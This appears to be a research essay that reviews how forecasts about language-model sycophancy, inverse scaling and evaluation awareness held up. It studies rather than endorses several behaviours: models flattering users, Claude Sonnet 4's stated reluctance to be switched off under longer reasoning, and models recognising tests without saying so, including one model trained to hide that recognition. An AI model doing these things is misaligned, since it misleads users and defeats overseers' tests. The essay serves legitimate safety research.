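OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card names GPT-4o as the predecessor of gpt-5-main, the version of GPT-5 that answers without long reasoning. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary, quotes the card's sycophancy figures. On a fixed set of messages chosen because they could provoke a bad reply, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and gpt-5-main scored 0.052, where lower is better. The reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking, scored better than both. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

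Anthropic also reported an improvement, but on a different measure. It found half as much sycophancy in Claude Opus 4.7 as in Opus 4.6 when people asked for relationship guidance. It had trained Opus 4.7 on data made to reduce this sycophancy, and saw improvements in other areas as well.

Sycophancy in the Gemini models rose and then fell. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) sent 350 prompts that pressed for agreement or praise to eight models from three generations and scored the answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (sycophantic).

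| Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to gpt-5-main | OpenAI's score on selected messages | 0.145 to 0.052 |
| GPT-4o to gpt-5-main | Frequency in early real traffic | Down 69% (free users) and 75% (paying users) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 | Anthropic's rate for relationship guidance | Halved |
| Gemini 2.0 to 2.5 | Keough's average without added instructions | 1.90 to 2.64 |
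| Gemini 2.5 to 3.0 | Keough's average without added instructions | 2.64 to 2.01 |

These measures can show whether each developer's models became more or less sycophantic, but not whether Claude flatters more than GPT-5. Keough's figures also need some caution because the main judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was one of the models under test. The five people who checked its scores were Keough, three relatives and one other person from his circle. DeepSeek V3, an outside judge, gave lower scores on average but mostly agreed.

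Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear trend in a broader sample. They sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies, and newer models were not consistently more or less sycophantic than older ones.

### The audit with 26 falls in 30 comparisons

*The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) makes the strongest claim of a general improvement. Bosnjakovic tested 18 models from six organizations between February and June 2026. Each question was a short passage with blanks. In most passages, one blank measured the behaviour and three were decoys intended to hide the purpose of the test. The measuring blank had five options, ranging from no sign of the behaviour to a strong sign.

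| Transition | Dimensions on which the newer model scored lower (better) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 | 7 of 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Flash | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 8 |
| Grok 3 mini to Grok 4 Fast | 4 of 6 |

In total, the newer model did better in 26 of 30 comparisons. Between models of the same generation, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, it did better in only 12 of 22, about what chance would produce. Bosnjakovic suggests that the improvement comes from the retraining that accompanies a new generation, but didn't test this.

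Five of the audit's dimensions measure sycophancy: deference to authority, agreement with false beliefs, emotional validation, moral approval and general deference. Others cover faults such as overconfidence or treating well-supported and weak views as equal. The published totals don't show how many of the 26 improvements were in sycophancy. They also count every improvement equally, whatever its size. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Haiku 4.5, the average fell by 0.22 points for deference to authority but only 0.04 for agreement with false beliefs. Since each model took each test only once, a change of 0.04 on a five-point scale could easily be noise.

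Bosnjakovic calculated that chance would produce a result this lopsided about three times in 100,000. But that calculation treats the 30 comparisons as independent, when they involve only four pairs of models. If GPT-5 is generally more likely than GPT-4.1 to pick the bluntest option, it will do better on many dimensions at once.

The audit's other main finding suggests that this dependence is strong. The organizations ranked similarly across dimensions, which implies an average rank correlation of about 0.49 between dimensions. If improvements between generations are equally correlated, the 30 comparisons contain about as much information as seven independent ones. An even stricter test counts each of the four model pairs as one observation. The newer model did better on most dimensions in all four pairs, which would happen by chance one time in 16.

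The audit and Keough's study also disagree about the same two models. Bosnjakovic found Gemini 2.5 Flash better than 2.0 Flash on all eight dimensions. Keough found it worse, with 2.5 Flash averaging 1.71 across all his conditions and 2.0 Flash averaging 1.43. Differences between the tests probably explain much of this disagreement. The audit had models pick a word to fill a blank, which leaves little room for flattery, whereas many of Keough's prompts invited open-ended praise. One prompt asked Gemini to confirm that a user's invented colour, "Blellow", was a breakthrough, and Gemini compared the user to Leonardo da Vinci.

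### Was the proxy wrong about scale?

The original finding was probably right about the models it covered, since Wei and colleagues saw the same trend in PaLM. But it was a mistake to assume that the trend would hold for other developers' models and for finished products. Results from OpenAI's pretrained models already contradicted that assumption in 2023. Wei and colleagues mention that ChatGPT and Google's Bard showed no significant sycophancy in preliminary tests, possibly because of extra training or standing instructions.

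The effect of size on sycophancy reversed between two Gemini generations. In the 2.5 generation, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than Flash (1.94 against 1.71). In the 3.0 generation, the Pro models were less sycophantic than Flash (1.46 against 1.53). The 3.0 difference is tiny, but a strong size effect should have been visible in both generations.

Researchers could check this directly by giving Perez and colleagues' questions to a recent family of pretrained models that differ only in size, then repeating the test after all the models receive the same further training. If agreement with the user rises with size before the further training but not after it, the proxy's prediction held for pretrained models and the further training hid the effect. If agreement does not rise with size even before the further training, the trend was specific to some older models.

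### Did developers train it away?

By 2023, developers could reduce sycophancy with little extra training. Wei and colleagues trained their models on statements whose truth did not depend on the user's stated opinion, which took about 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model. On questions without a correct answer, the trained models repeated the user's view between 4.7% and 10.0% less often. All but the smallest also almost stopped endorsing obviously false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, to please the user.

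The timing of the later improvements also fits this explanation. GPT-5 came out after OpenAI had promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and OpenAI says it made significant advances in reducing it. Anthropic describes targeted training for Opus 4.7. In both cases, the forecast may have failed because the warning led the developer to fix the problem. Neither company has published a comparison with an otherwise identical model that lacked the fix, so the fix's contribution to the fall is unknown.

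Some of the apparent progress on sycophancy may be stubbornness. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares how often models adopt a position when a user endorses it and when a source described as reliable does. Models that yielded less to users also tended to yield less to these sources. Models also yielded less to both when the researchers instructed them not to be sycophantic. A test can detect stubbornness by including users who are right and counting how often the model accepts their corrections.

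### Did the old tests miss the behaviour?

Modern chatbots can flatter in ways that a multiple-choice question about politics won't reveal. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for what the user was already inclined to do than against it, which was typical of current models. The slanted advice was still informative, since on average it moved people away from their initial inclination.

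*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes two sycophancy benchmarks that rank the same models in opposite orders. Gemini was the most sycophantic on SycEval, which mainly measures explicit agreement on facts, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which covers subtler ways of protecting the user's self-image.

Most tests also leave out what a chatbot has learned about its user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages that invited unwarranted agreement. Putting a profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of unwarranted agreement by 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation that revealed a person's character also raised it, even when that person wasn't the user. Long neutral text lowered it slightly. A new model could therefore flatter less than its predecessor on single questions but more in a product that remembers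 its users.

Sycophancy still seems fairly common in real conversations where people want reassurance. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic reports sycophancy in 9% of the conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Anthropic's classifier checked whether Claude kept its position when challenged, which a single-message test can't measure. No comparable earlier figure is available, so these rates can't show whether sycophancy has risen or fallen.

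Researchers could check whether the original survey questions still measure sycophancy by giving them and a newer conversational test to the same old and new models. If only the survey scores improve, the survey no longer measures the behaviour. If both improve, the decline in sycophancy is probably real, though the comparison wouldn't show what caused it.

Deliberate mitigation most likely explains the drop in sycophancy in GPT-5 and Opus 4.7, because the developers worked on the behaviour and it then fell by half or more on their own measures. Mitigation doesn't explain the rise in Gemini 2.5 or the flat trend across 54 models. Those results suggest that later training can raise or lower sycophancy, and that model size alone doesn't reliably predict it.

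### Scoring the two forecasts

The main score for the size forecast uses the developers' own figures and Keough's, because these measure sycophancy specifically. The forecast was right about Gemini 2.5 and wrong about GPT-5, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.0. Without GPT-5 and Opus 4.7, whose developers reported working on sycophancy, it was right in one of the two remaining transitions. On the audit's broader measures, it was wrong in all four transitions.

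| Entry | Size effect | Effect of preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Larger, more capable models will agree with users more | Giving people's approval more weight in training will make a model agree more |
| Date | December 2022 | October 2023 |
| Registered or reconstructed | Reconstructed from Perez and colleagues | Reconstructed from Sharma and colleagues |
| Direction | Right in 1 of 4 transitions, or 1 of 2 without the reported fixes | Right for the GPT-4o update, a single case that became known because it went wrong |
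| Size | None predicted for later models | None predicted |
| Mechanism | Unsettled: the trend appeared in Anthropic's models and PaLM but not in OpenAI's pretrained models | Partly supported: OpenAI blamed user feedback among other changes, and the preference for agreement varies widely between datasets |

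## Inverse scaling: trends that reversed in larger models

Developers kept changing how they trained their models while researchers were measuring sycophancy, so nobody could tell whether the original size trend would have continued without those changes. Inverse scaling allows a cleaner test because the questions have known right answers and each larger model's score can be compared with the trend from smaller ones.

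### The Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. Entrants submitted at least 300 examples, a plot of results for GPT-3 models of different sizes, and an argument for why the failure mattered. The organizers then ran the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, which made it harder to win by exploiting a quirk of GPT-3. Paid workers also answered a sample from each winning task and agreed with the answer key at least 98% of the time. Without that check, a task with a wrong answer key could have won, because better models would score worse on it.

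The contest attracted 99 entries, and 11 won third prizes of $5,000. The organizers awarded none of the larger prizes, mainly because the entries did not show convincingly that the failures would matter in the real world. They sorted the winners by probable cause:

| Proposed cause | Winning tasks |
|---|---|
| Memorized text overrides the instructions | Resisting Correction (repeat a sentence, errors included), Memo Trap (give a famous saying a new ending), Redefine (treat π as 462), Prompt Injection (copy a command without obeying it) |
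| Imitation of human mistakes | Modus Tollens (recognize a valid deduction that people often get wrong) |
| Confusion with an easier task | NeQA (answer questions containing "not"), Sig Figs (round to significant figures, not decimal places), Pattern Match Suppression (break a repeating pattern), Into the Unknown (choose the fact that adds something new) |
| Correct but misleading examples | Hindsight Neglect (judge a bet by its odds after seeing only good bets that won and bad bets that lost), Repetitive Algebra (solve an equation after a run of equations with mostly the same answer) |

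On NeQA, more ability can lower a model's score. In one question, the model must complete the statement that a beagle is not a type of ___ with "dog" or "pigeon". The smallest models can't handle the format, so they answer at random and are right about half the time. Larger models link "beagle" to "dog" but miss the "not", so they choose "dog" and score below half. In many of the model families, this happened once training used more than about 10²² arithmetic operations.

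### Six of the eleven curves turned back up

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM models on the winning tasks. (Jason Wei, who led this study, is not the Wei who led the one on sycophancy.) The largest PaLM has 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Of the eleven tasks, four still showed inverse scaling and six were U-shaped, with performance falling and then recovering as models grew. Performance on the last task, Repetitive Algebra, rose throughout.

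A model could recover on a task without mastering it. On four of the six U-shaped tasks, the largest PaLM still scored below the smallest. That comparison is a little unfair because some small models score well for bad reasons. The right answer to every Modus Tollens question is "Yes", so a model that always says yes gets 100%, as the smallest PaLM did.

The labels can also depend on a single data point. An earlier version of the paper undercounted the U-shaped tasks because Wei had accidentally swapped two results for the 62-billion-parameter model.

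PaLM's published scores allow a stricter test of extrapolation. Its three larger models have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, with each step up in size roughly eightfold or ninefold, and all were trained on the same amount of text. A forecaster in 2022 with scores for only the 8 and 62 billion parameter models would have seen accuracy fall between them on five tasks. The simplest forecast would have been that it would fall by the same amount again.

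| Task | 8 billion | 62 billion | Forecast for 540 billion | Observed at 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeQA | 46.3% | 29.0% | 11.7% | 40.0% |
| Memo Trap | 33.5% | 31.0% | 28.5% | 40.2% |
| Into the Unknown | 49.6% | 36.0% | 22.4% | 36.7% |
| Redefine | 64.7% | 56.7% | 48.7% | 44.1% |
| Sig Figs | 37.8% | 26.8% | 15.8% | 59.9% |

Only Redefine fell again. The forecasts missed by 20.6 percentage points on average, while the persistence baseline, which repeats the 62-billion-parameter model's score, missed by 13.3. Prompt Injection, which is measured differently, also got worse between the first two sizes and then improved. For these few tasks and this single model family, assuming no change would have been more accurate than extending the trend.

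### Why a falling curve might turn

Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor" task. In NeQA, the distractor is to answer the question as though the "not" were missing. In their account, small models can do neither task, medium-sized models learn the distractor, and large models learn the real task. They call this hypothesis speculative and did not test it.

It does explain why small models are a poor guide to the turn. On questions with two options, suppose a model does the real task on a share *t* of them, does the distractor on a share *d*, and guesses the rest. Then

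accuracy = *t* + ½(1 − *t* − *d*)

In the following invented example, two curves fit the three smaller models perfectly:

| Parameters | Measured accuracy | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 billion | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 100 billion | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| 1 trillion | not yet known | 34.4% | 38% |

With *n* as the number of tenfold increases in size, curve A is 33.3 + 16.7 × 0.4ⁿ, which keeps falling but flattens out near 33%. Curve B is 50 − 13*n* + 3*n*², which reaches its lowest point at about 150 billion parameters and then recovers. The data give no reason to prefer either curve.

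The distractor account offers a plausible explanation for each curve. At 100 billion parameters, a model might do the distractor task on 28% of questions and guess on the rest, getting half of those right, for an accuracy of 36%. It would also score 36% if it did the distractor task on 40% of questions, did the real task on 12% and guessed on the other 48%. In the second case the model has begun to learn the real task, but the overall score doesn't show this.

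A forecaster could look for that second pattern by asking each question many times, because a model that has started to learn the real task should answer some questions correctly almost every time. She could also test the distractor task separately, though Wei and colleagues warn that this would be imperfect because the two tasks may affect each other.

The type of cause only weakly predicted which curves would recover. McKenzie and colleagues thought recovery was easier to explain for distractors and misleading examples than for memorized text. On PaLM, both tasks with misleading examples improved at the largest size, but only two of the four distractor tasks were U-shaped, the same number as among the four tasks involving memorized text.

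### TruthfulQA

The best-known earlier case of inverse scaling is on *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. When GPT-3 models of four sizes were asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest gave a true but unhelpful answer about glass, and the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. In the related GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one about a sixtieth of its size. The best model tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person.

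To write 437 of the questions, Lin and colleagues tested candidates on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right. This probably made that model look worse than the smaller GPT-3 models. But GPT-Neo/J, which wasn't used for filtering, showed a similar trend. When the researchers changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. Most of the decline therefore seems to come from models imitating what people write.

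Lin and colleagues included a forecast in the paper, which is unusual in this literature. They thought that making GPT-3 five times larger would be unlikely to improve its score dramatically, and that scaling was more promising if combined with methods such as fine-tuning or better instructions.

The forecast about training has held up well. Models that used new methods, such as searching the web or learning from human feedback, soon did better on the benchmark, though the best remained far below the human score. McKenzie and colleagues also cite work in which human feedback reversed the size trend for common misconceptions. The forecast about size is harder to judge. Wei and colleagues point to a U-shaped curve on a version of TruthfulQA in another benchmark, but performance can recover from a low point without improving dramatically. A prediction from the 2021 graph that future chatbots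 would repeat more and more myths would have been wrong about these later models.

### What later models do on the old tasks

GPT-4 provided an early test of whether these trends would continue in a new model generation. McKenzie and colleagues obtained its results on five of the prize tasks, and OpenAI published its result on a sixth. GPT-4 did well on Modus Tollens, Into the Unknown, Repetitive Algebra and Hindsight Neglect. Its results on Pattern Match Suppression were mixed, and on Memo Trap it scored below every GPT-3 model. On Hindsight Neglect, accuracy had fallen across three increasing sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 scored 100%.

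By 2025 several of the tasks had become easy. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave nine of them to Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. All three models scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, and most were nearly perfect on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra. Reasoning probably helped, since the largest PaLM's NeQA score rose from 40% to 89% when Wei and colleagues showed it one worked example with the reasoning written out. Current frontier models routinely reason before answering, so the original curves are now mainly of historical interest, though nobody appears to have published results on the full set of tasks for the 2026 flagship models.

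Inverse scaling still appears in newer tests. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examines models that process images as well as text. In at least three of the four model families it covers, a larger model did worse than a smaller model from the same family on 13 kinds of test question, including solving jigsaws and combining several views of a scene. Another 29 kinds showed this pattern in exactly two families.

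### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Gema and colleagues looked for inverse scaling in reasoning time. They designed tasks to provoke it and tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team:

- Counting two objects, such as an apple and an orange, with irrelevant mathematics or computer code inserted before the question. The answer is always 2.
- Predicting students' grades from their habits. Hours of study mattered most, while sleep and stress were tempting but poor guides.
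- Solving logic puzzles in which each clue rules out some arrangements.
- Answering 15 sets of questions about attitudes relevant to safety, from the same collection as Perez and colleagues' sycophancy tests.

They varied reasoning in two ways. In one, they told the model how much to reason. In the other, they let it decide, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. These were some of the clearest results:

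| Measure | Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting correctly despite mathematics | Claude Opus 4 | nearly 100% | 85–90% |
| The same, with five distractions and length left to the model | DeepSeek R1 | 70% | 30% |
| Counting correctly despite code | Claude Opus 4 | nearly 100% | about 80% |
| Accepting being switched off | Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 47% |
| The same | o3 | 72% | 76% |

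In the grades task, more reasoning led Claude Opus 4 to rely less on hours of study and more on sleep and stress. Giving models a few examples of real students and their grades corrected this in almost every model.

Most of the safety questions showed flat or noisy trends. The only consistent decline that Gema and colleagues highlight was Sonnet 4's greater reluctance to be switched off. The model stated this attitude in multiple-choice answers, which may not predict what it would do. Its longer reasoning often included doubts about whether the preference was real. With 15 sets of questions and nine models, I would want to see the result again on new questions before relying on it.

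Accuracy on ordinary arithmetic problems didn't decline either, and distractions about philosophy or psychology lowered it by at most about two percentage points. Performance on the prize tasks mostly stayed flat or improved with more reasoning. Enlarging a model and giving it more time to reason therefore seem to expose different weaknesses, so forecasters can't substitute one for the other.

### Does the extra reasoning cause the errors?

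When a model chooses how long to reason, a long answer may be a sign that its reasoning went wrong. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reviews studies in which shorter answers were more accurate on average. One explanation is that a model finishes quickly when it starts well and keeps revising when it starts badly.

The logic puzzles fit this explanation. All nine models did worse on their longer answers when they chose the length themselves, but several did better with more reasoning when the researchers set the amount.

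Setting the amount of reasoning gives better evidence of whether it affects accuracy, and Claude models still got worse at counting when they had to reason for longer. But the instructions required them to use their full reasoning allowance, which few users would ask for. When the researchers allowed the models to stop early, Opus 4 lost less accuracy on the questions with code.

In the same study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined with just one distraction on the counting questions with mathematics, while Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 declined only with several. This suggests some progress between generations, but on the questions with code, Sonnet 4 declined more clearly than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The study does not seem to have been replicated on the frontier models of 2026, so it is unknown whether they still have this weakness.

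The effect is as inconsistent as the effect of reasoning effort on reward hacking, but it is a good reason for developers to test a model's behaviour at several reasoning lengths, including the longest users can select.

### When is it safe to extend a trend?

Testing more model sizes helps only if they cover a wide enough range. Anthropic supplied the contest with eight sizes of one model, but the largest had a tenth as many parameters as the largest PaLM. Adding eight more sizes below it would have measured the decline more precisely without showing how larger models would perform.

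Three model sizes are too few for any forecast that depends on the shape of the curve, because a curve with one bend can pass through any three points. A fourth size begins to test the shape. I would want at least five, so that the forecaster can fit the curve to the smaller four and check it against the fifth. The forecast should then extend only about as far beyond the fifth model as the fifth is beyond the fourth. Even this would not catch a reversal that starts just beyond the fifth model.

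A trend is more trustworthy if it appears in several model families and survives small changes to the test. Most of the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks showed inverse scaling in several families, but for many of them the trend did not survive small changes. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example to the prompt, the trends on all four tasks that had still shown inverse scaling on PaLM became U-shaped or flat.

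Forecasters also benefit from knowing why a behaviour should keep getting worse. McKenzie and colleagues expected prompt injection, in which a model obeys commands hidden in the text it is processing, to remain a problem because models had no built-in way to tell instructions from other text. Performance followed an inverted U, improving with size among small models and then worsening in larger ones, so a forecaster who tested only the small models would have been falsely reassured. McKenzie and colleagues added that developers might fix the problem by marking the different parts of the input during training, so even this forecast should be conditional on how models are trained.

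### How selection exaggerates a trend

Researchers who choose tasks because they show a trend will tend to overestimate it. If noise alone determined the scores on the 99 contest entries, scores would still fall steadily from the smallest GPT-3 model to the largest on about four of them, because four model sizes can be ranked in 24 orders. The tests on private models make luck an unlikely explanation for the actual winners, but many studies have no such second test.

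The contest's judges gave most credit for a steady decline and rejected very bumpy curves, which biased the selection against tasks where performance had already begun to recover. The winning tasks therefore can't show how often a decline lasts. They also can't show how common inverse scaling is among ordinary tasks, because entrants were searching for failures.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) gives a better idea of how common inverse scaling is. Small models systematically beat large ones on 115 of 1,485 problems, or 7.7%. On those 115, small models averaged 66.1% and large ones 41.5%, which the paper describes as a very large effect. But the researchers chose these problems because small models did better on them, so part of the gap may be due to chance. Choosing the problems using half of the models and measuring the gap in the other half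 would give a fairer estimate.

### Scoring the three forecasts

Anyone using the prize results and the reasoning study as forecasts has to derive the predictions after the fact. McKenzie and colleagues thought performance would probably keep declining only on prompt injection tasks, and they warned that scaling trends can reverse.

| Entry | Inverse Scaling Prize | TruthfulQA | Longer reasoning |
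|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Larger models will keep getting worse on the winning tasks | A fivefold increase in size won't dramatically improve truthfulness, but combining scale with other methods will help more | Later reasoning models will also do worse on these tasks when they reason for longer |
| Date | 2022 | September 2021 | July 2025 |
| Registered or reconstructed | Reconstructed | Stated in the paper, but not registered | Reconstructed |
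| Direction | Right for 4 of 11 tasks on PaLM, and for 1 of 5 clear results on GPT-4 | Right about training, unsettled about size | Untested on the frontier models of 2026 |
| Size | On five falling PaLM tasks, off by 20.6 points on average, against 13.3 for persistence | No figure given | None predicted |
| Mechanism | The distractor account is plausible but untested | Supported: models imitated common misconceptions, and new training methods helped | Partly supported: distraction is visible in the reasoning, but long reasoning may also be a symptom of error |

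## Evaluation awareness: a disputed scaling law and a measurement problem

Evaluation awareness affects how far anyone can trust the evidence on reward hacking and sycophancy, because most of that evidence comes from tests. Researchers disagree about whether evaluation awareness grows predictably with model size, and they measure it in three ways that often produce different results.

### Asking, counting remarks and reading activations

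The most direct way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a finished transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. Researchers often summarize the answers with AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The score doesn't show whether the model would have considered the question unprompted.

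Researchers can also count how often a model mentions testing unprompted in its written reasoning. This gives only a lower limit on how often the model recognizes a test, because it can notice one without mentioning it.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can record its activations, the numbers that each layer computes while processing a prompt. They do this for one set of prompts that suggests a test and another that suggests real use, then calculate the difference between the two average activations. A linear probe scores any new prompt by how far its activations lie in the direction of that difference. A high AUROC means that the activations contain information separating the two kinds of prompt, but not that the model uses it.

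Each measure can change while another stays the same. When Williams and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 for reward hacking, a separate copy of the model identified 100% of the transcripts as tests, but GPT-5.2's reasoning explicitly mentioned an alignment test in only 1.2% of them.

Models' internal signals of evaluation awareness also don't reliably match their remarks about being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In every model, a probe on the best layer separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7, yet at least 93.9% of responses contained no sign of awareness. The probe hardly helped predict which prompts would produce a remark. In the last stage of training Olmo3-32B, the share of responses with some sign of awareness rose from 3.8% to 6.1%, while the direction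 of the internal signal barely changed.

Training can even make a model mention tests less often in its reasoning while it still recognizes them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Qwen3.5-27B trained to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, and to say nothing about tests in its reasoning. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, the model added the sign to 99.7% of answers. In a sample of its reasoning, it called the prompt a test question 17.0% of the time, about half the original model's 34.5%. A falling rate of such remarks therefore can't show that models have stopped noticing tests.

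### The power law of September 2025

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, used probes on open models with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters. They built the probes from about 200 contrasting examples and tried them on 400 other prompts, half typical of tests and half of real use. For each model, they took the layer where the probe worked best and recorded how far its AUROC was from 0.5. They concluded that this distance follows a power law:

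distance from chance = *cN*ᵏ

where *N* is the number of parameters and *c* and *k* are constants. They proposed using the law to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models. That goes well beyond what they measured, since a model that can tell a test from real use may still behave the same way in both.

Any such law has to fail eventually, because AUROC can't exceed 1 and the distance therefore can't exceed 0.5. For example, if the distance were 0.2 at 8 billion parameters and 0.3 at 70 billion (invented figures), *k* would be about 0.19, and the predicted distance would reach 0.5 at about 1.1 trillion parameters. The text of the paper gives no value for *k*, so a forecaster can use the law to predict only the direction of change, not its size.

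The trend also depends on which models are included. Chaudhary and colleagues say they studied 15 models in four families, but they name only ten: five from Gemma 3, two each from Phi-3 and Llama 3.1, and one from GPT-OSS. The other five may be from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, which they left out of the main analysis because its pattern was anomalous and earlier work suggested that Qwen models had seen some benchmarks in training. In their appendix, the signal in Qwen doesn't grow with model size. Leaving out a family partly because its results look odd makes the remaining trend look more regular than it is. Even among the models they kept, the largest Gemma 3 was an outlier.

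### The study of June 2026

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) applied much the same method to 11 models, including Qwen. Manek also asked each model directly whether the same 400 prompts came from tests. In the table, a depth of 0% is the start of the network and 100% is its last layer.

| Model | Parameters | Best probe AUROC | Depth of best layer | Correct when asked |
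|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 33% | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 96% | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.792 | 97% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.690 | 56% | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.754 | 2% | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.730 | 3% | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.756 | 89% | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.660 | 98% | 61.0% |
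| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.586 | 30% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 0.873 | 38% | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 0.694 | 43% | 51.5% |

As model size increases in Qwen, the signal rises, drops at 7 billion parameters and then partly recovers. In Gemma 2, it weakens with every increase in size. A rough check across all 11 models gives a rank correlation of −0.52 between size and probe score. Larger models therefore tended to have weaker signals, but with so few models, this could be due to chance.

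The position of the signal changed more than its strength. It was strongest near the end of the network in most of the smaller Qwen and Gemma models, but in the first few layers of the two largest Qwen models. Manek suggests that larger models may represent "this is a test" as a general property of the prompt, available from the start. Like Manek, I am cautious about that reading. Early layers have done little processing, so the probe may be detecting vocabulary and layout there rather than anything like a judgement.

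The strength of the internal signal was also only weakly related to how well a model answered. The smallest Llama had the strongest signal but answered at chance, and it gave a usable answer to only 60% of the prompts. Across the 11 models, the rank correlation between probe score and accuracy was −0.26.

Manek checked whether Qwen had memorized these prompts. Given the first 60% of a question, no model in any family reproduced much of the rest. The prompts were also harder for every model to predict than similar ones from the same dataset, whereas memorization would have made them easier. Qwen may still have learned from general discussion of AI testing, but these checks weaken the case for leaving Qwen out.

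### Which claim survives?

The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. Neither found steady growth with model size in Qwen 2.5, the only family they share. Both found the strongest signal in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen within the first few layers. The Gemma 3 outlier peaked at layer 3, which fits the shift towards early layers that Manek saw in other large models.

Part of the remaining disagreement comes from sampling. Two of the four families in the first study had only two sizes, so any difference between the two would look like a trend. The upper end of that study's range depends on a single model with 70 billion parameters, while Manek's largest has 32 billion, so a rise that begins above 32 billion would appear only in the first study. The scoring may also differ. Chaudhary and colleagues counted a probe that ranked the prompts in reverse as a strong signal, whereas Manek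 appears to have taken the highest AUROC in one direction only.

The evidence supports the claim that open models of almost every size contain information that separates typical test prompts from typical real ones, and that in some families the larger models separate them better. It doesn't support a single scaling law for all families, because Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 don't follow one. Training also affects the signal. Heidari and colleagues found it in Olmo models that had only been pretrained, and it became clearer after the first stage of further training.

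The cues models use to identify a test may also change with size. In a follow-up, *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) had six small open models explain why they took a prompt for a test. Below 5 billion parameters, formatting and artificial-looking details made up more than 90% of the reasons. At around 12 billion, they made up about 60%, and most of the rest were inferences about the prompt's purpose or memories of known benchmarks. The models' stated reasons may not be the real ones. But if the cues do change with size, forecasts based on small models could be wrong here, much as they were on the inverse-scaling tasks.

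### What changed between frontier models

Outsiders can't read the activations of closed models, so they ask the models whether they are being tested and count how often the models mention it. In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognize evaluations. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), nine frontier models in that study classified 1,000 transcripts as evaluation or deployment, with AUROCs of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts. These results provide a baseline but don't show a change between model generations.

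Li and colleagues then tested 12 models on a newer set of 746 transcripts. The newest model scored highest in each of the three closed families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, made a closer comparison for Claude by running Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 through simulated research work at an AI company. Anthropic published the results in its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026).

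| Comparison | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | AUROC when asked | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Oldest to newest of three OpenAI models | AUROC when asked | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | Picking the test from a pair | 72% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | Recognizing a single test when asked | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | Remarks about testing | 11.0% | 2.3% |
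| Claude Sonnet 4.5, during training | Remarks about testing | 20% | 80% |

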